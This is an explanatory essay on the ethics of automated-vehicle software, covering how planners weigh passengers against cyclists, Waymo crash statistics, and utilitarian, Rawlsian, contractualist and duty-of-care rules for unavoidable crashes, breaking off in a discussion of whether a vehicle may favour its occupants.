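# Whose interests should an automated vehicle serve? Ethics for software that drives and negotiates on people's behalf

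## What does an automated vehicle decide for people, and whose interests are involved?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does the driving, with or without a person supervising. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts such systems into levels. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, describes the systems now on the road. Level 2 systems, which ordinary buyers can get, steer and brake, but the driver has to stay alert and ready to take over at any moment. In China, 70.5 percent of new passenger vehicles had them by July 2026, according to an official quoted in Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development*. Level 4 systems drive without supervision, but only within limits such as a particular part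 of a city. Robotaxis, the driverless cars that people hail through an app, are Level 4.

There are about 8,000 robotaxis worldwide, according to an International Energy Agency figure cited in Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*. Roughly half belong to Waymo, an Alphabet company, which runs 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. The same article dates Hyundai-backed Motional's switch to driverless service in Las Vegas to early December 2026. Tesla offers driverless rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). Beijing, Wuhan, Guangzhou, Abu Dhabi and Dubai also have regular services, while Germany still tests with safety staff aboard, according to inSüdthüringen's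 *Autonomes Fahren*. Waymo had planned to start in London in September but had no permit by the middle of that month, according to Popa's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (2026).

The software in an automated vehicle is an agent, which means it chooses actions on behalf of a person. That person is the user, usually whoever is sitting inside. The other road users are everyone else the vehicle affects (pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers and their passengers). They bear part of the consequences without having been asked.

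### How the software picks a path

Driving software repeats a loop several times a second. It locates the vehicle and the things around it using cameras, radar and other sensors, then predicts where each will be over the next few seconds. For example, it may predict that the cyclist ahead will probably hold her line and that the van at the kerb may pull out. It then generates candidate paths and scores each one with a formula called the cost function, which adds up whatever the designers count as bad about a path. The vehicle follows the path with the lowest score, and the loop starts again with new sensor readings.

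A planner that Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, use at Delft University of Technology has a cost function with four terms:

cost = w₁ × length + w₂ × smoothness + w₃ × obstacle clearance + w₄ × traffic rules

Each term measures one kind of fault in a path: too long, too jerky, too near an obstacle, or through an area that the traffic rules put off limits. Each w is a weight that somebody chose. None of the terms refers to a person, but a short, smooth path mainly benefits the people inside the vehicle, and clearance matters most to whoever is next to it, particularly a cyclist. So the ratio between the weights for length and clearance determines how much of the passenger's time the vehicle will give up to leave the cyclist another half metre of room. A consideration that has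 no term gets a weight of zero, whether or not anyone intended that.

A vehicle with a hurried passenger might come up behind a cyclist on a narrow two-way road. It can pass close while staying in its lane, pass wide to give the cyclist room but move towards oncoming traffic, or wait behind. The table shows invented scores for each option on three faults (higher is worse), with totals under three sets of weights.

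| Path | Passenger's delay | Crowding the cyclist | Use of the oncoming lane | Total, equal weights | Total, cyclist term doubled | Total, cyclist and oncoming-lane terms doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| Pass wide | 1 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 17 |
| Wait | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 12 | 12 |

With equal weights, the vehicle squeezes past the cyclist. Doubling the weight on crowding the cyclist makes the vehicle swing wide, and doubling the weight on the oncoming lane as well makes it wait. The road, the cyclist and the passenger are the same in all three columns. Whoever set the weights ranked the interests of the people involved long before the vehicle met this cyclist.

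Suryana and colleagues simulated almost exactly this case. Their baseline planner penalized use of the oncoming lane so heavily that the vehicle trailed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. In a second run, they added a supervising layer that kept a score between 0 and 1 for each of three parties: the occupant (who wants to make progress), the cyclist (who wants safety and comfort) and the policymaker (who wants vehicles to keep to their lane). At 11.5 seconds, the occupant's score had dropped below the threshold of 0.7. The planner then found a new path through the oncoming lane, and the vehicle passed the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds.

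In this model, the cyclist's score also fell while the vehicle waited behind her, because the researchers assumed that a cyclist tolerates a vehicle within eight metres for only five seconds. A wide pass puts an oncoming driver at risk, but no score represents that driver. The researchers concede that their thresholds do not capture how a human judges whether it is safe to pass with traffic coming the other way. Their layer can usefully detect when someone is poorly served, but they leave open how a planner should choose when the parties' reasons conflict, so someone still has to decide whose interests matter more.

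Planners use constraints as well as weights. A constraint rules out a path no matter how much it would save; the Delft formulation, for example, confines the vehicle to a safe region even if leaving it would save the passenger time. Some newer systems have no such formula to inspect. 설 (2026), in *美 웨이모는 도쿄·中바이두는 런던…韓 자율주행 어디까지 왔나*, contrasts the older modular design, in which engineers build perception, judgement and control separately, with "end-to-end" systems, in which one learned model goes from sensor data to a driving path. A learned system still trades the passenger's time against the cyclist's room every time it overtakes, but the trade-off comes from the driving examples and the training objective, where it is harder to find and change deliberately.

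### The parties

The occupant wants a safe, quick and smooth ride. The owner, who in a private car is usually the same person, also cares about repair bills and insurance. A fleet operator wants many paid trips per vehicle, few claims and to keep its permit. The manufacturer, or the firm that writes the driving software, wants to sell its product and avoid lawsuits and recalls. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes a July 2026 recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, of more than a hundred vehicles that had failed to identify smoke. Other road users want to get where they are going without injury, fright or needless delay. The public authority wants fewer casualties overall, traffic that keeps moving and obeys the rules, and a clear path for fire engines.

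These wants conflict less than the cyclist case might suggest. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a vehicle operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines* that these two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down the programmes. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to protect people outside their vehicles. They have much less reason to care about minor incidents that never reach the news, such as a pass that leaves a cyclist shaken but unhurt.

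In a private car the owner, the occupant and the user are mostly one person, and at Level 2 that person can also overrule the software by taking the wheel. A robotaxi passenger hands over far more decisions in advance and keeps little control. According to Engadget, Waymo and Tesla give her a "Pull Over" command that ends the ride at a safe stopping place. The operator also becomes a second principal, meaning a party on whose behalf an agent acts, and there can be more than two. Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem for intelligent* describes an arrangement, now spreading from London to Manchester, in which Pony.ai supplies the driving technology, Verne manages the fleet and Uber brings the passengers. If that vehicle hurries past a cyclist, it may be doing so to get the passenger to an appointment or to reach the fleet's next booking.

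Often the vehicle has no passenger. Teoh and colleagues looked at 64 crashes of driverless Waymo vehicles and found nobody inside in 31 of them. An empty vehicle on its way to a pick-up has no occupant whose safety or comfort could weigh against the cyclist's. The only remaining user is the operator, whose interest is time and money.

The two arrangements also differ in scale. One impatient driver affects the cyclists on one route, but a fleet's cost function applies to every ride, which makes it more like a traffic regulation than a driver's temperament. Waymo gives more than 500,000 rides a week, according to 설. Changing the weights to save ten seconds per ride would save about 1,400 hours a week, and the change would disadvantage other road users just as often.

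### Preferences, interests and rights

The claim that a vehicle should "respect" all these people could mean at least three things, because the vehicle might respect their preferences, their interests or their rights. A person's preferences are what she would choose. Her interests are what is good for her, whether or not she would choose it. Her rights limit what others may do to her, even if they would gain a great deal by violating them.

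What people prefer is usually in their interests, but not always. Of the 33 occupied Waymo vehicles in Teoh and colleagues' crash sample, five had at least one person without a seat belt. Those people presumably preferred to ride unbelted, though it was plainly against their interests. The same may be true of the hurried passenger behind the cyclist. She would say "go" if asked, but her interest in avoiding a head-on collision with a lorry outweighs the seconds she would gain. An agent that follows her preference will overtake, even though holding back may serve her interests better.

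The cyclist has preferences too, such as wanting the vehicle to be somewhere else. She has weightier interests in avoiding injury and in having a ride calm enough that she will cycle again tomorrow. She also has a right to be on the road, and most people would add a right not to be run down to save time. That right holds however many people would benefit from violating it, so running her down would be wrong even if it saved a thousand passengers a minute each.

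Rights are harder to apply to risk. Every overtaking manoeuvre, however careful, carries a small chance of hurting the cyclist. If she had a right against any risk at all, nobody could pass her and hardly anybody could drive. Her right therefore has to permit some risk, but people dispute how much and for whose benefit. Preferences and interests fit naturally into a cost function as weighted terms, while a right looks more like a constraint. The software itself works only with measurable stand-ins for these, such as metres of clearance and seconds of close following, and an engineer decided what each one stands for.

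### Three kinds of decision

Public debate has concentrated on unavoidable crashes, modelled on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. In the vehicle version, the brakes fail and the software must choose a victim. Such choices are possible but very rare. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or roughly one every 780,000 miles. None was fatal, and the researchers judged that the Waymo vehicle was not the primary contributor in 54 of them. Only a small fraction of the 64 could have given the software time to choose between victims.

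An automated vehicle routinely divides risk and delay among people, as in the cyclist case, or when it chooses how fast to drive past a school gate or how much room to leave a parked car whose door might open. No single choice is dramatic, but together they determine who carries the risk of traffic and who loses time. Suryana and colleagues complain that research has neglected these everyday choices in favour of the trolley problem.

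An automated vehicle also negotiates right of way. Suppose parked cars leave room for only one vehicle and two arrive from opposite ends. Either could go first, and what each should do depends on what the other will do. The software can treat a cyclist's path as roughly fixed when it plans how to pass her, but edging into the gap changes the other driver's behaviour, and so changes the prediction the software started from. The weight the software gives to its user's time then also determines how hard the vehicle pushes to go first, and a driver who learns that automated vehicles always give way can take advantage of this.

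### What the crash record shows

The best independent evidence so far concerns Waymo, largely because no other operator publishes enough mileage. Teoh and colleagues, who work at IIHS, read the crash reports that operators had to file with the US government for 2021 to 2024 and counted the crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless vehicles had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 68 percent. The reduction ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, and there were too few miles in Austin to estimate one. Across all areas, the rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower.

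*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless vehicles and human drivers, so it can include every operator that files reports. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle hit the one in front about once for every eight times it was hit from behind, while for human drivers the two are equal. These proportions don't measure how often the vehicles crash, but they are consistent with the Waymo figures.

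The Waymo comparison leaves out freeways and does not apply to other companies. Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their rollout in Austin. The injury figure also makes the vehicles look safer than they are, because some travel empty, with no occupants who could be injured. Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42 percent of the apparent gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone.

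An overall crash rate also doesn't show who benefits. It could fall by two thirds while people outside the vehicle gained little. Teoh and colleagues had data on just three crashes involving cyclists, which gives a rate 1.19 times the human rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be well under half the human rate or more than three times it.

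## How would the main moral theories settle a conflict between road users?

Philosophers and engineers have proposed several rules for the rare crashes in which the software has time to influence who gets hurt. The rules give different answers even when the facts are simple, as an invented example shows.

An automated vehicle carries one passenger along a road with a wall beside it, and a lorry is following too closely. A cyclist rides out of a side lane without looking, and the vehicle cannot stop in time. Under option A, it brakes as hard as it can and stays in its lane, so it hits the cyclist at a lower speed, but the lorry may run into the back of it. Under option B, it brakes hard and swerves into the wall, so it only clips the cyclist. Under option C, it brakes gently, so the lorry does not hit it, but it hits the cyclist at nearly full speed. The lorry driver is unharmed under all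 three options.

| Option | Passenger's chance of survival | Cyclist's chance of survival | Expected deaths | Lower of the two chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake hard in lane | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| B: brake hard and swerve into the wall | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C: brake gently | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Expected deaths are the two chances of dying added together, so for A the figure is 0.10 + 0.70.

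The simplest rule puts the occupant first, and a vehicle that follows it chooses C. Compared with A, C raises the passenger's chance by 5 percentage points and lowers the cyclist's by 20. Under this rule, any gain to the passenger, however small, outweighs any loss to the cyclist. Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), a philosophy blog, calls the rule the "Randian" algorithm, after Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness. Milder forms of partiality have serious defenders.

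### Minimising harm

Utilitarianism is the theory that the right action has the best total consequences, counting everyone's welfare equally. In 2014 the transport researcher Noah Goodall proposed that vehicles in unavoidable crashes should minimise overall harm. According to *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), the psychologist Joshua Greene later called such vehicles "utilitarian cars". In the example, a utilitarian car takes A because it has the fewest expected deaths.

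That answer holds even if the two lives don't count exactly equally. Moving from A to C lowers the cyclist's chance by four times as much as it raises the passenger's, so C beats A only if the passenger's life counts more than four times as much as the cyclist's. Moving from A to B lowers the passenger's chance by twice as much as it raises the cyclist's, so B beats A only if the cyclist's life counts more than twice as much as the passenger's. The answer is more sensitive to errors in the estimates. If the cyclist's true chance under C were 0.25 instead of 0.10, A and C would tie. D'Amato and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no system could accurately predict the outcome of a collision several seconds ahead, so an error of that size is quite possible.

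Someone also has to decide what the software should count. Suppose the elderly passenger has ten years left to live and the cyclist has sixty. If the software counts years of life rather than deaths, the expected loss is 43 years under A, 35 under B and 54.5 under C, so the vehicle chooses B and drives its passenger into the wall.

The philosopher Patrick Lin pointed out another awkward result, which D'Amato and colleagues repeat. Suppose a vehicle has to hit one of two cyclists, and only one wears a helmet. The cyclist with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a vehicle that minimises deaths would hit her. The rule penalises her for taking care, and cyclists who learned of it might stop wearing helmets. A utilitarian can reply that this harm belongs in the total. That seems right, but the total then includes how millions of people would respond to the rule. No vehicle can work that out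 in an emergency, so someone would have to do it beforehand.

A more basic objection is that harm isn't the only thing that matters. The philosopher Philippa Foot started the discussion of runaway trolleys in 1967 by comparing two cases. A trolley driver whose brakes have failed can stay on a track where he will kill five workmen, or steer onto another where he will kill one. A surgeon can save five patients by killing a sixth person for his organs. In both cases one death replaces five, yet most people think the driver may steer away and the surgeon may not operate. Foot argued that the driver will kill somebody whatever he does, and killing one is less bad than killing five, whereas the surgeon is choosing between killing one person and letting five die.

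In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) applies the same distinction to the road. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the automated vehicle brakes, he will slide into the pedestrians and kill them. If it accelerates into him, it will kill him but deflect the skid. A vehicle programmed only to minimise deaths would have to ram him. Keeling thinks that it may brake, because requiring it to intervene and kill the motorcyclist asks too much. This is a strong counterexample to pure harm minimisation, but it helps little with the invented cyclist, whom the vehicle itself hits under every option.

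### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

Derek Leben, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, set out an alternative in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). He took the method from John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if a "veil of ignorance" kept them from knowing who they would be in it. In this imagined situation, which Rawls called the original position, nobody can choose rules to favour herself, because she doesn't know which rules would do so.

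In Leben's proposal, the vehicle first estimates each person's probability of survival under each available action. It then works out which action a self-interested person would agree to from the original position, where she does not know whether she is the passenger or the cyclist. Leben adopts Rawls's assumption that she would use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. The software therefore finds the lowest survival chance under each option (0.30, 0.50 and 0.10) and chooses B, where that chance is highest.

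A lot depends on that assumption about maximin. Someone behind the veil might assume that she had an equal chance of being either person. Her chance of survival would then be 0.60 under A, 0.50 under B and 0.525 under C, so she would choose A if she only wanted to stay alive. The economist John Harsanyi raised this objection against Rawls and concluded that the veil of ignorance supports utilitarianism. Rawls answered that people in the original position don't know the probabilities and are choosing institutions to live under for life, so they have good reason to secure an acceptable minimum. His answer does not apply well to a crash, because the software supplies the probabilities and an even chance of dying is hardly an acceptable minimum.

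Maximin also ignores how much everybody except the worst-off person loses. Suppose B gave the passenger and the cyclist a 0.31 chance of survival each. A vehicle following Leben's rule would still prefer B to A, taking 59 percentage points from the passenger to give the cyclist one. The rule ignores the number of people too. If there were four passengers, each with the passenger's original chances, the vehicle would still swerve into the wall, and expected deaths would rise from 1.1 under A to 2.5. The rule looks much better against C, which leaves the cyclist almost no chance in order to make somebody who is already fairly safe slightly safer. A less extreme rule could give extra weight to the worst-off person while still counting what others lose.

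Keeling rejected Leben's answer in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), and his 2019 paper adds a practical objection that he considers decisive. A vehicle can't be certain how many people a collision will involve, so it can't be certain of each person's chance of survival. Leben's algorithm also needs explicit rules, which learned driving systems lack. Both points apply equally to a vehicle that calculates expected deaths at the moment of a crash, since it needs the same estimates.

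### What each person could reasonably reject

Behind Rawls's veil, everyone involved reasons as a single chooser. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism treats them as separate people. On his view, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it, which we determine by comparing one person's objection with another's.

One simple way to apply this is to measure each person's complaint by how much survival chance she loses compared with her best option. Under A, the cyclist's complaint is 20 points, because she would do better under B, and the passenger's is 5. Under B, the passenger loses 45 points. Under C, the cyclist loses 40. The strongest complaint against A is weaker than the strongest against B or C, so A is the hardest option to reject.

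Harm minimisation also favours A, but the two approaches give different answers when more people are involved. Suppose a swerve would lower the passenger's chance of survival by 40 percentage points and raise that of each of five pedestrians by 10. A vehicle that minimises expected deaths would swerve, because the pedestrians' combined gain of 50 points is larger than the passenger's loss. On Scanlon's approach people cannot pool their complaints, and no single pedestrian has as much at stake as the passenger, so the vehicle would stay on course. That may seem fair with five pedestrians, but it is much harder to accept with fifty, when staying on course means five more expected deaths among them to spare one person a 40-point loss.

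The strength of a complaint can also depend on things other than the size of the loss. The passenger chose to ride and benefits from the trip, and the cyclist is already in much greater danger under A, but she rode out without looking. For B to beat A, considerations like these would have to make each point of her loss count more than twice as much as each point of his. Contractualism supplies no figure for this. Some critics have made the related objection that Scanlon's formula is empty, because anyone who already believes that an act is wrong will also believe that its victim can reasonably reject it.

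It also matters when people raise their complaints, because a rule for vehicles is set long before anybody knows who will be in a crash. If everyone spent as much time on bicycles as in automated vehicles, a rule of minimising deaths would give each of them the best chance of staying alive, and few could reasonably object to it. But people don't share the roles equally, and someone who cycles every day and never takes a robotaxi has reason to prefer a rule that protects cyclists more.

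### A duty of care to each road user

None of the calculations so far depends on how the cyclist came to be in danger. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, look to Foot's early work and that of the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson for a way to go beyond minimising harm. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports that they think it helps to separate people who are "involved" in a dangerous situation from those who are not.

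Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, and his collaborators at Ford use a similar distinction in rules that a vehicle could follow. Ford has a policy of always following the law. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Gerdes says the project began with the question of whether that policy applies to automated driving, and when, if ever, an automated vehicle might ethically break a traffic law. D'Amato, Gerdes and colleagues treat driving as a social contract in the resulting paper. Traffic codes, court decisions and jury instructions already set out what people on the road owe each other. The duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others, is central.

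In their scheme, the vehicle owes this duty to each road user separately and may not breach it towards one person to resolve a conflict with another. Within that limit, it may break a traffic rule if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it and obeying the rule would lead to greater harm. This follows the legal defence of necessity, which excuses an offence when there was no other reasonable way to avoid a greater harm. Otherwise, the vehicle obeys explicit rules. Where a rule leaves room for judgement, with words such as "when safe to do so", the vehicle may choose manoeuvres that help people get where they are going, as long as the risk is reasonable.

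To turn this into software, D'Amato and colleagues draw three envelopes around the vehicle. The outermost covers the area in which another road user's movements might force the vehicle to brake or steer uncomfortably. The next, the duty-of-care envelope, marks the smallest distance that still counts as reasonable care. That distance can vary with speed, weather and whether the other party is a pedestrian or a car. The innermost, the collision envelope, is the vehicle's outline plus a margin for sensor error. Anyone about to enter either of the inner two is an "imminent hazard".

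When it predicts a collision, the planner looks for a path that avoids it, keeps everyone outside the duty-of-care envelope and obeys the traffic code. If it finds none, it gives up the required distance to the hazard but keeps it from everyone else. If that still doesn't avoid the collision, it may also break the traffic code, as long as it can then return to lawful driving or reach a safe state. When no path avoids the collision, it brakes and steers as hard as it can to soften the impact while still keeping everyone else outside the envelope.

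In the paper's example, a pedestrian suddenly steps in front of an automated vehicle on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the oncoming lane is empty, the vehicle crosses the line and goes round him. It owes him this even if he was breaking the rules by crossing there. If a car is coming the other way, the vehicle stays in its lane, brakes fully and hits him, because swerving would endanger the oncoming driver, who had no part in creating the danger.

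In the invented cyclist case, these rules favour A. Gentle braking doesn't soften the impact as much as the vehicle could, and a swerve into the wall doesn't leave the vehicle in a safe state. The vehicle still owes the careless cyclist care, but it may not transfer her danger to someone else. If a fallen tree had blocked the road instead, and the cyclist had been riding properly alongside, the verdict would change even with the same survival figures for A, B and C. She would be a bystander, and every option that hit her would breach the duty. The vehicle would have to brake in its lane and hit the tree, even if that was worse for its passenger than any of the three. A rule based only on survival chances would give the same verdict in both cases.

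Respecting bystanders in this way can lead to more deaths. In the case of the oncoming car, suppose that if the vehicle stays in its lane, the passenger is safe but the pedestrian has a 0.20 chance of surviving. If it swerves, the pedestrian is safe, and the passenger and the oncoming driver, who both have airbags, each have a 0.90 chance. Staying in the lane means 0.80 expected deaths and swerving means 0.20, but the vehicle still stays in its lane. It would do so even if the worst likely result of swerving were a scraped door, because D'Amato and colleagues count every collision as harm, however minor. They accept that their principles don't guarantee the best outcome, but think it more important that nobody has to weigh one person's worth against another's and that a crash draws in no new victims.

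Setting the size of the duty-of-care envelope still involves some weighing of people's interests. A large envelope protects bystanders but rules out evasive manoeuvres that might save the pedestrian, so D'Amato and colleagues warn against making it too cautious. Deciding what distance is reasonable therefore also means deciding how much risk one person may impose on another. Gerdes says in *How Duty of Care Defines Society’s Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles* that his model leaves developers some freedom to differ on such points.

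The paper's further claim that existing law makes "endless philosophical debate" unnecessary goes too far. Traffic law reflects a long history of judgements about safety and mobility, so it is a better starting point than any one engineer's opinion. But legislators and judges wrote it for human drivers, who can't compare three paths in a fraction of a second. When the law requires no more of a driver because no driver could have done more, that limit doesn't necessarily apply to an automated vehicle.

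### Do such cases teach anything about driving?

These arguments all rely on imagined collisions, which many researchers doubt have much to do with real traffic. Philosophers use "the trolley problem" to mean the question of why some people, using some methods, may kill a few to save many, when others using different methods may not. Frances Kamm, one of the main contributors to the literature on that problem, imagined a self-driving ambulance as early as 1996. Its designers had to decide in advance whether it would always rush dying patients to hospital, even if that meant hitting pedestrians.

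The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2018) doubts that vehicles could face such choices at all, because a vehicle moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the dilemma, and one moving too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose. Rebecca Davnall goes further in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, arguing from vehicle dynamics that the car should always make the best emergency stop it can. This is good advice for most emergencies, but it doesn't remove the ethical question. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue that "hitting the brakes" can't settle how a vehicle should distribute risk in regular traffic.

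Keeling argues that trolley cases are useful even if no automated vehicle ever meets one. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes much of how real gases behave although no real gas is ideal. A trolley case removes most of the detail so that people can see whether one feature, such as killing rather than letting die, makes a moral difference. If it does in the simplified case, it probably does in a messier one, unless somebody can explain why not.

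Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids made a different objection in 2016, which Nyholm restates in his 2023 chapter. In a trolley case everyone knows what each choice will lead to. People who program vehicles have only probabilities, and often don't know how severe a harm would be. Nyholm and Smids called reasoning about risk "categorically different" from reasoning about known facts. Keeling replies with the standard model of decision under risk. The vehicle lists the ways the world might be (for example, the pedestrian steps out or he doesn't) and chooses the action with the highest expected value:

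expected value of an action = sum, over all the ways the world might be, of (probability × value of the outcome)

Trolley cases help us set values, such as how much worse it is to kill a pedestrian than to let him die. A planner needs those values however uncertain the road is, because uncertainty affects the probabilities of outcomes rather than the values.

The reply only partly succeeds. Suppose that either the passenger or the cyclist must die. A vehicle could always save the passenger, or it could in effect toss a coin. Both policies lead to exactly one death, yet many people would consider the coin fairer. The policies differ in the chances they give each person, and a case with a known outcome can't show that difference. The dispute between A and B is also about chances, since it concerns whether to even them out when doing so means more expected deaths. Keeling defines an outcome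 broadly enough that it could cover the fairness of the procedure. But to find out how much that fairness is worth, people would have to think about cases that involve risk, and Nyholm and Smids were right that classic trolley cases leave risk out.

Their other complaint was that trolley cases ignore moral and legal responsibility. Nyholm notes that when a student asks whether pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley would mean going to jail, the teacher usually tells her to set the law aside. Nobody can do that after a real crash. Kamm and the philosopher Antti Kauppinen add that the people in a trolley case are all equally innocent, whereas in traffic it may be fair for someone who recklessly created the danger to bear more of it. Keeling answers that he never expected trolley cases to settle everything, and that the difference between killing and letting die can still matter even if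 responsibility is important. He is right, but leaving out responsibility makes trolley cases much less useful for deciding what a vehicle should do. The fallen tree and the careless cyclist, for example, call for different responses because of facts about responsibility that a standard trolley case omits.

Nassim JafariNaimi raises another objection, that the comparison with the trolley problem forces ethics into a utilitarian framework in which only numbers count. This objection fits some uses of the trolley problem better than it fits the original literature. Nyholm points out that Foot and Thomson used their cases to defend non-utilitarian distinctions.

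Himmelreich also questioned how the results could be applied to a vehicle with learned software. Keeling accepts that this objection defeats algorithms such as Leben's. But he distinguishes a decision procedure, a method for deliberating, from a criterion of rightness, which explains what makes an act right. A utilitarian can believe that total welfare makes acts right and still advise people to act out of gratitude or kindness rather than calculate. Similarly, moral principles can guide the people who design a vehicle without being coded into its software. For instance, a team that accepted the duty-of-care view could test a learned planner on simulated emergencies and reject any version that swerved into bystanders.

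The last disagreement is about politics. Himmelreich argued that a trolley case calls for one person's judgement, while society must decide how vehicles behave, and its members need a compromise because they disagree about moral principles. Keeling agrees that a solution needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, because a society could agree on an immoral rule. He also notes that laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments and still have wide support. Much of his reply assumes that Himmelreich means "social choice" in the economists' sense, a formula that turns individual preferences into a collective ranking. Nyholm reads Himmelreich as wanting something looser, more like democratic deliberation. On that reading, Himmelreich's and Keeling's positions are close, since citizens who deliberate about vehicles will use moral arguments, including some that involve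 trolley cases.

Trolley cases are therefore useful for testing principles, because one good case, like Keeling's skidding motorcyclist, can show that a simple rule leaves something out. They are far less useful for setting priorities, because they start after most of the important decisions have been made. When the novelist Dorothy Allison heard the problem of choosing whom to save with a single lifeboat, she said the only proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Nyholm quotes, takes the same view of trolley cases.

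For the invented cyclist, the equivalent question is why the vehicle was passing a side lane too fast to stop. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a vehicle needs over a third less distance to brake from 40 km/h than from 50. Himmelreich finds the harder ethical questions in ordinary situations like this. In *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, published in The Conversation, he compares decisions about crosswalks and left turns to a health department's choice between hiring another restaurant inspector and keeping a free-needle programme. In both cases, it is uncertain whom the decision will affect and by how much. The same is true of choosing how fast a fleet should pass side lanes. Slowing down adds a few seconds to every passenger's trip to prevent a collision that almost none of them would ever have had.

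## May a vehicle favour the people it carries?

Partiality means giving the user's interests more weight than the equal interests of others, and it comes in degrees. A vehicle could count its passenger's life as worth slightly more than a stranger's, or it could refuse to expose the passenger to any extra danger, whatever the harm to others. In the earlier example of the cyclist and the lorry, the passenger's life had to count more than four times as much before the vehicle would brake gently for his sake. Public argument has mostly been about the extreme version, and much of it goes back to one interview.

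### The Mercedes-Benz episode

In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz, spoke to the magazine Car and Driver at the Paris Motor Show. The magazine reported that the company's future automated cars would give priority to the people they carried, and quoted him as saying "Save the one in the car." Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, also gives von Hugo's reason, which is that sacrificing the car may save the people in front of it at first, but nobody knows what happens to them next, so the car should save the people who can definitely be saved.

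Mercedes-Benz soon disowned the remark. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed a statement from Daimler, the parent company at the time. According to Daimler, neither programmers nor automated systems are entitled to weigh the value of human lives, and German law does not permit deciding in favour of one person and against another. The company said it had never decided in favour of occupants and that its engineers were working to keep vehicles out of such dilemmas.

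Mercedes-Benz also claimed that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo by leaving out some of his words. When Jalopnik asked, Car and Driver had not yet heard of any error. Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* printed the same words and said the company's safety executives had told the magazine this, though it may have reprinted the quotation. Without a transcript, it is hard to tell whether the missing words would have changed the meaning.

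Daimler's approach of preventing the dilemma has academic support. In *Self-Driving Vehicles, Autonomy and Justice*, Bracanović thinks no solution to the dilemma is likely to be generally acceptable, partly because passengers and pedestrians differ so much, and he prefers technology that reduces deaths. But driving cautiously enough to prevent dilemmas makes passengers' journeys longer, so the question of whether a vehicle may favour its passengers remains.

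### Can a driver pass on her right to protect herself?

Most people think nobody has to give up her own life to save a stranger. If a driver may put herself first, perhaps her software may put her first too.

Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, tests this with a careful driver called Sherry. Through a freak fault, her car leaves the road and heads for Peter, who is sunbathing in a park. She can let it hit him or steer into a ravine, probably to her death. Many philosophers believe that people have a "prerogative", a permission to give their own interests extra weight, because morality would otherwise demand too much of them. Kauppinen leaves open whether Sherry has one here. If she does, it permits her to let the car hit Peter, but it would not permit her to steer into him if the car were heading for the ravine instead.

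Now suppose a stranger with a remote control could send the car either way. His own life is not at stake, so he has no such reason to prefer Sherry. Kauppinen puts the programmer of an automated vehicle in the stranger's position, so the programmer has to treat Sherry and Peter as an outsider would, even if Sherry may not have to.

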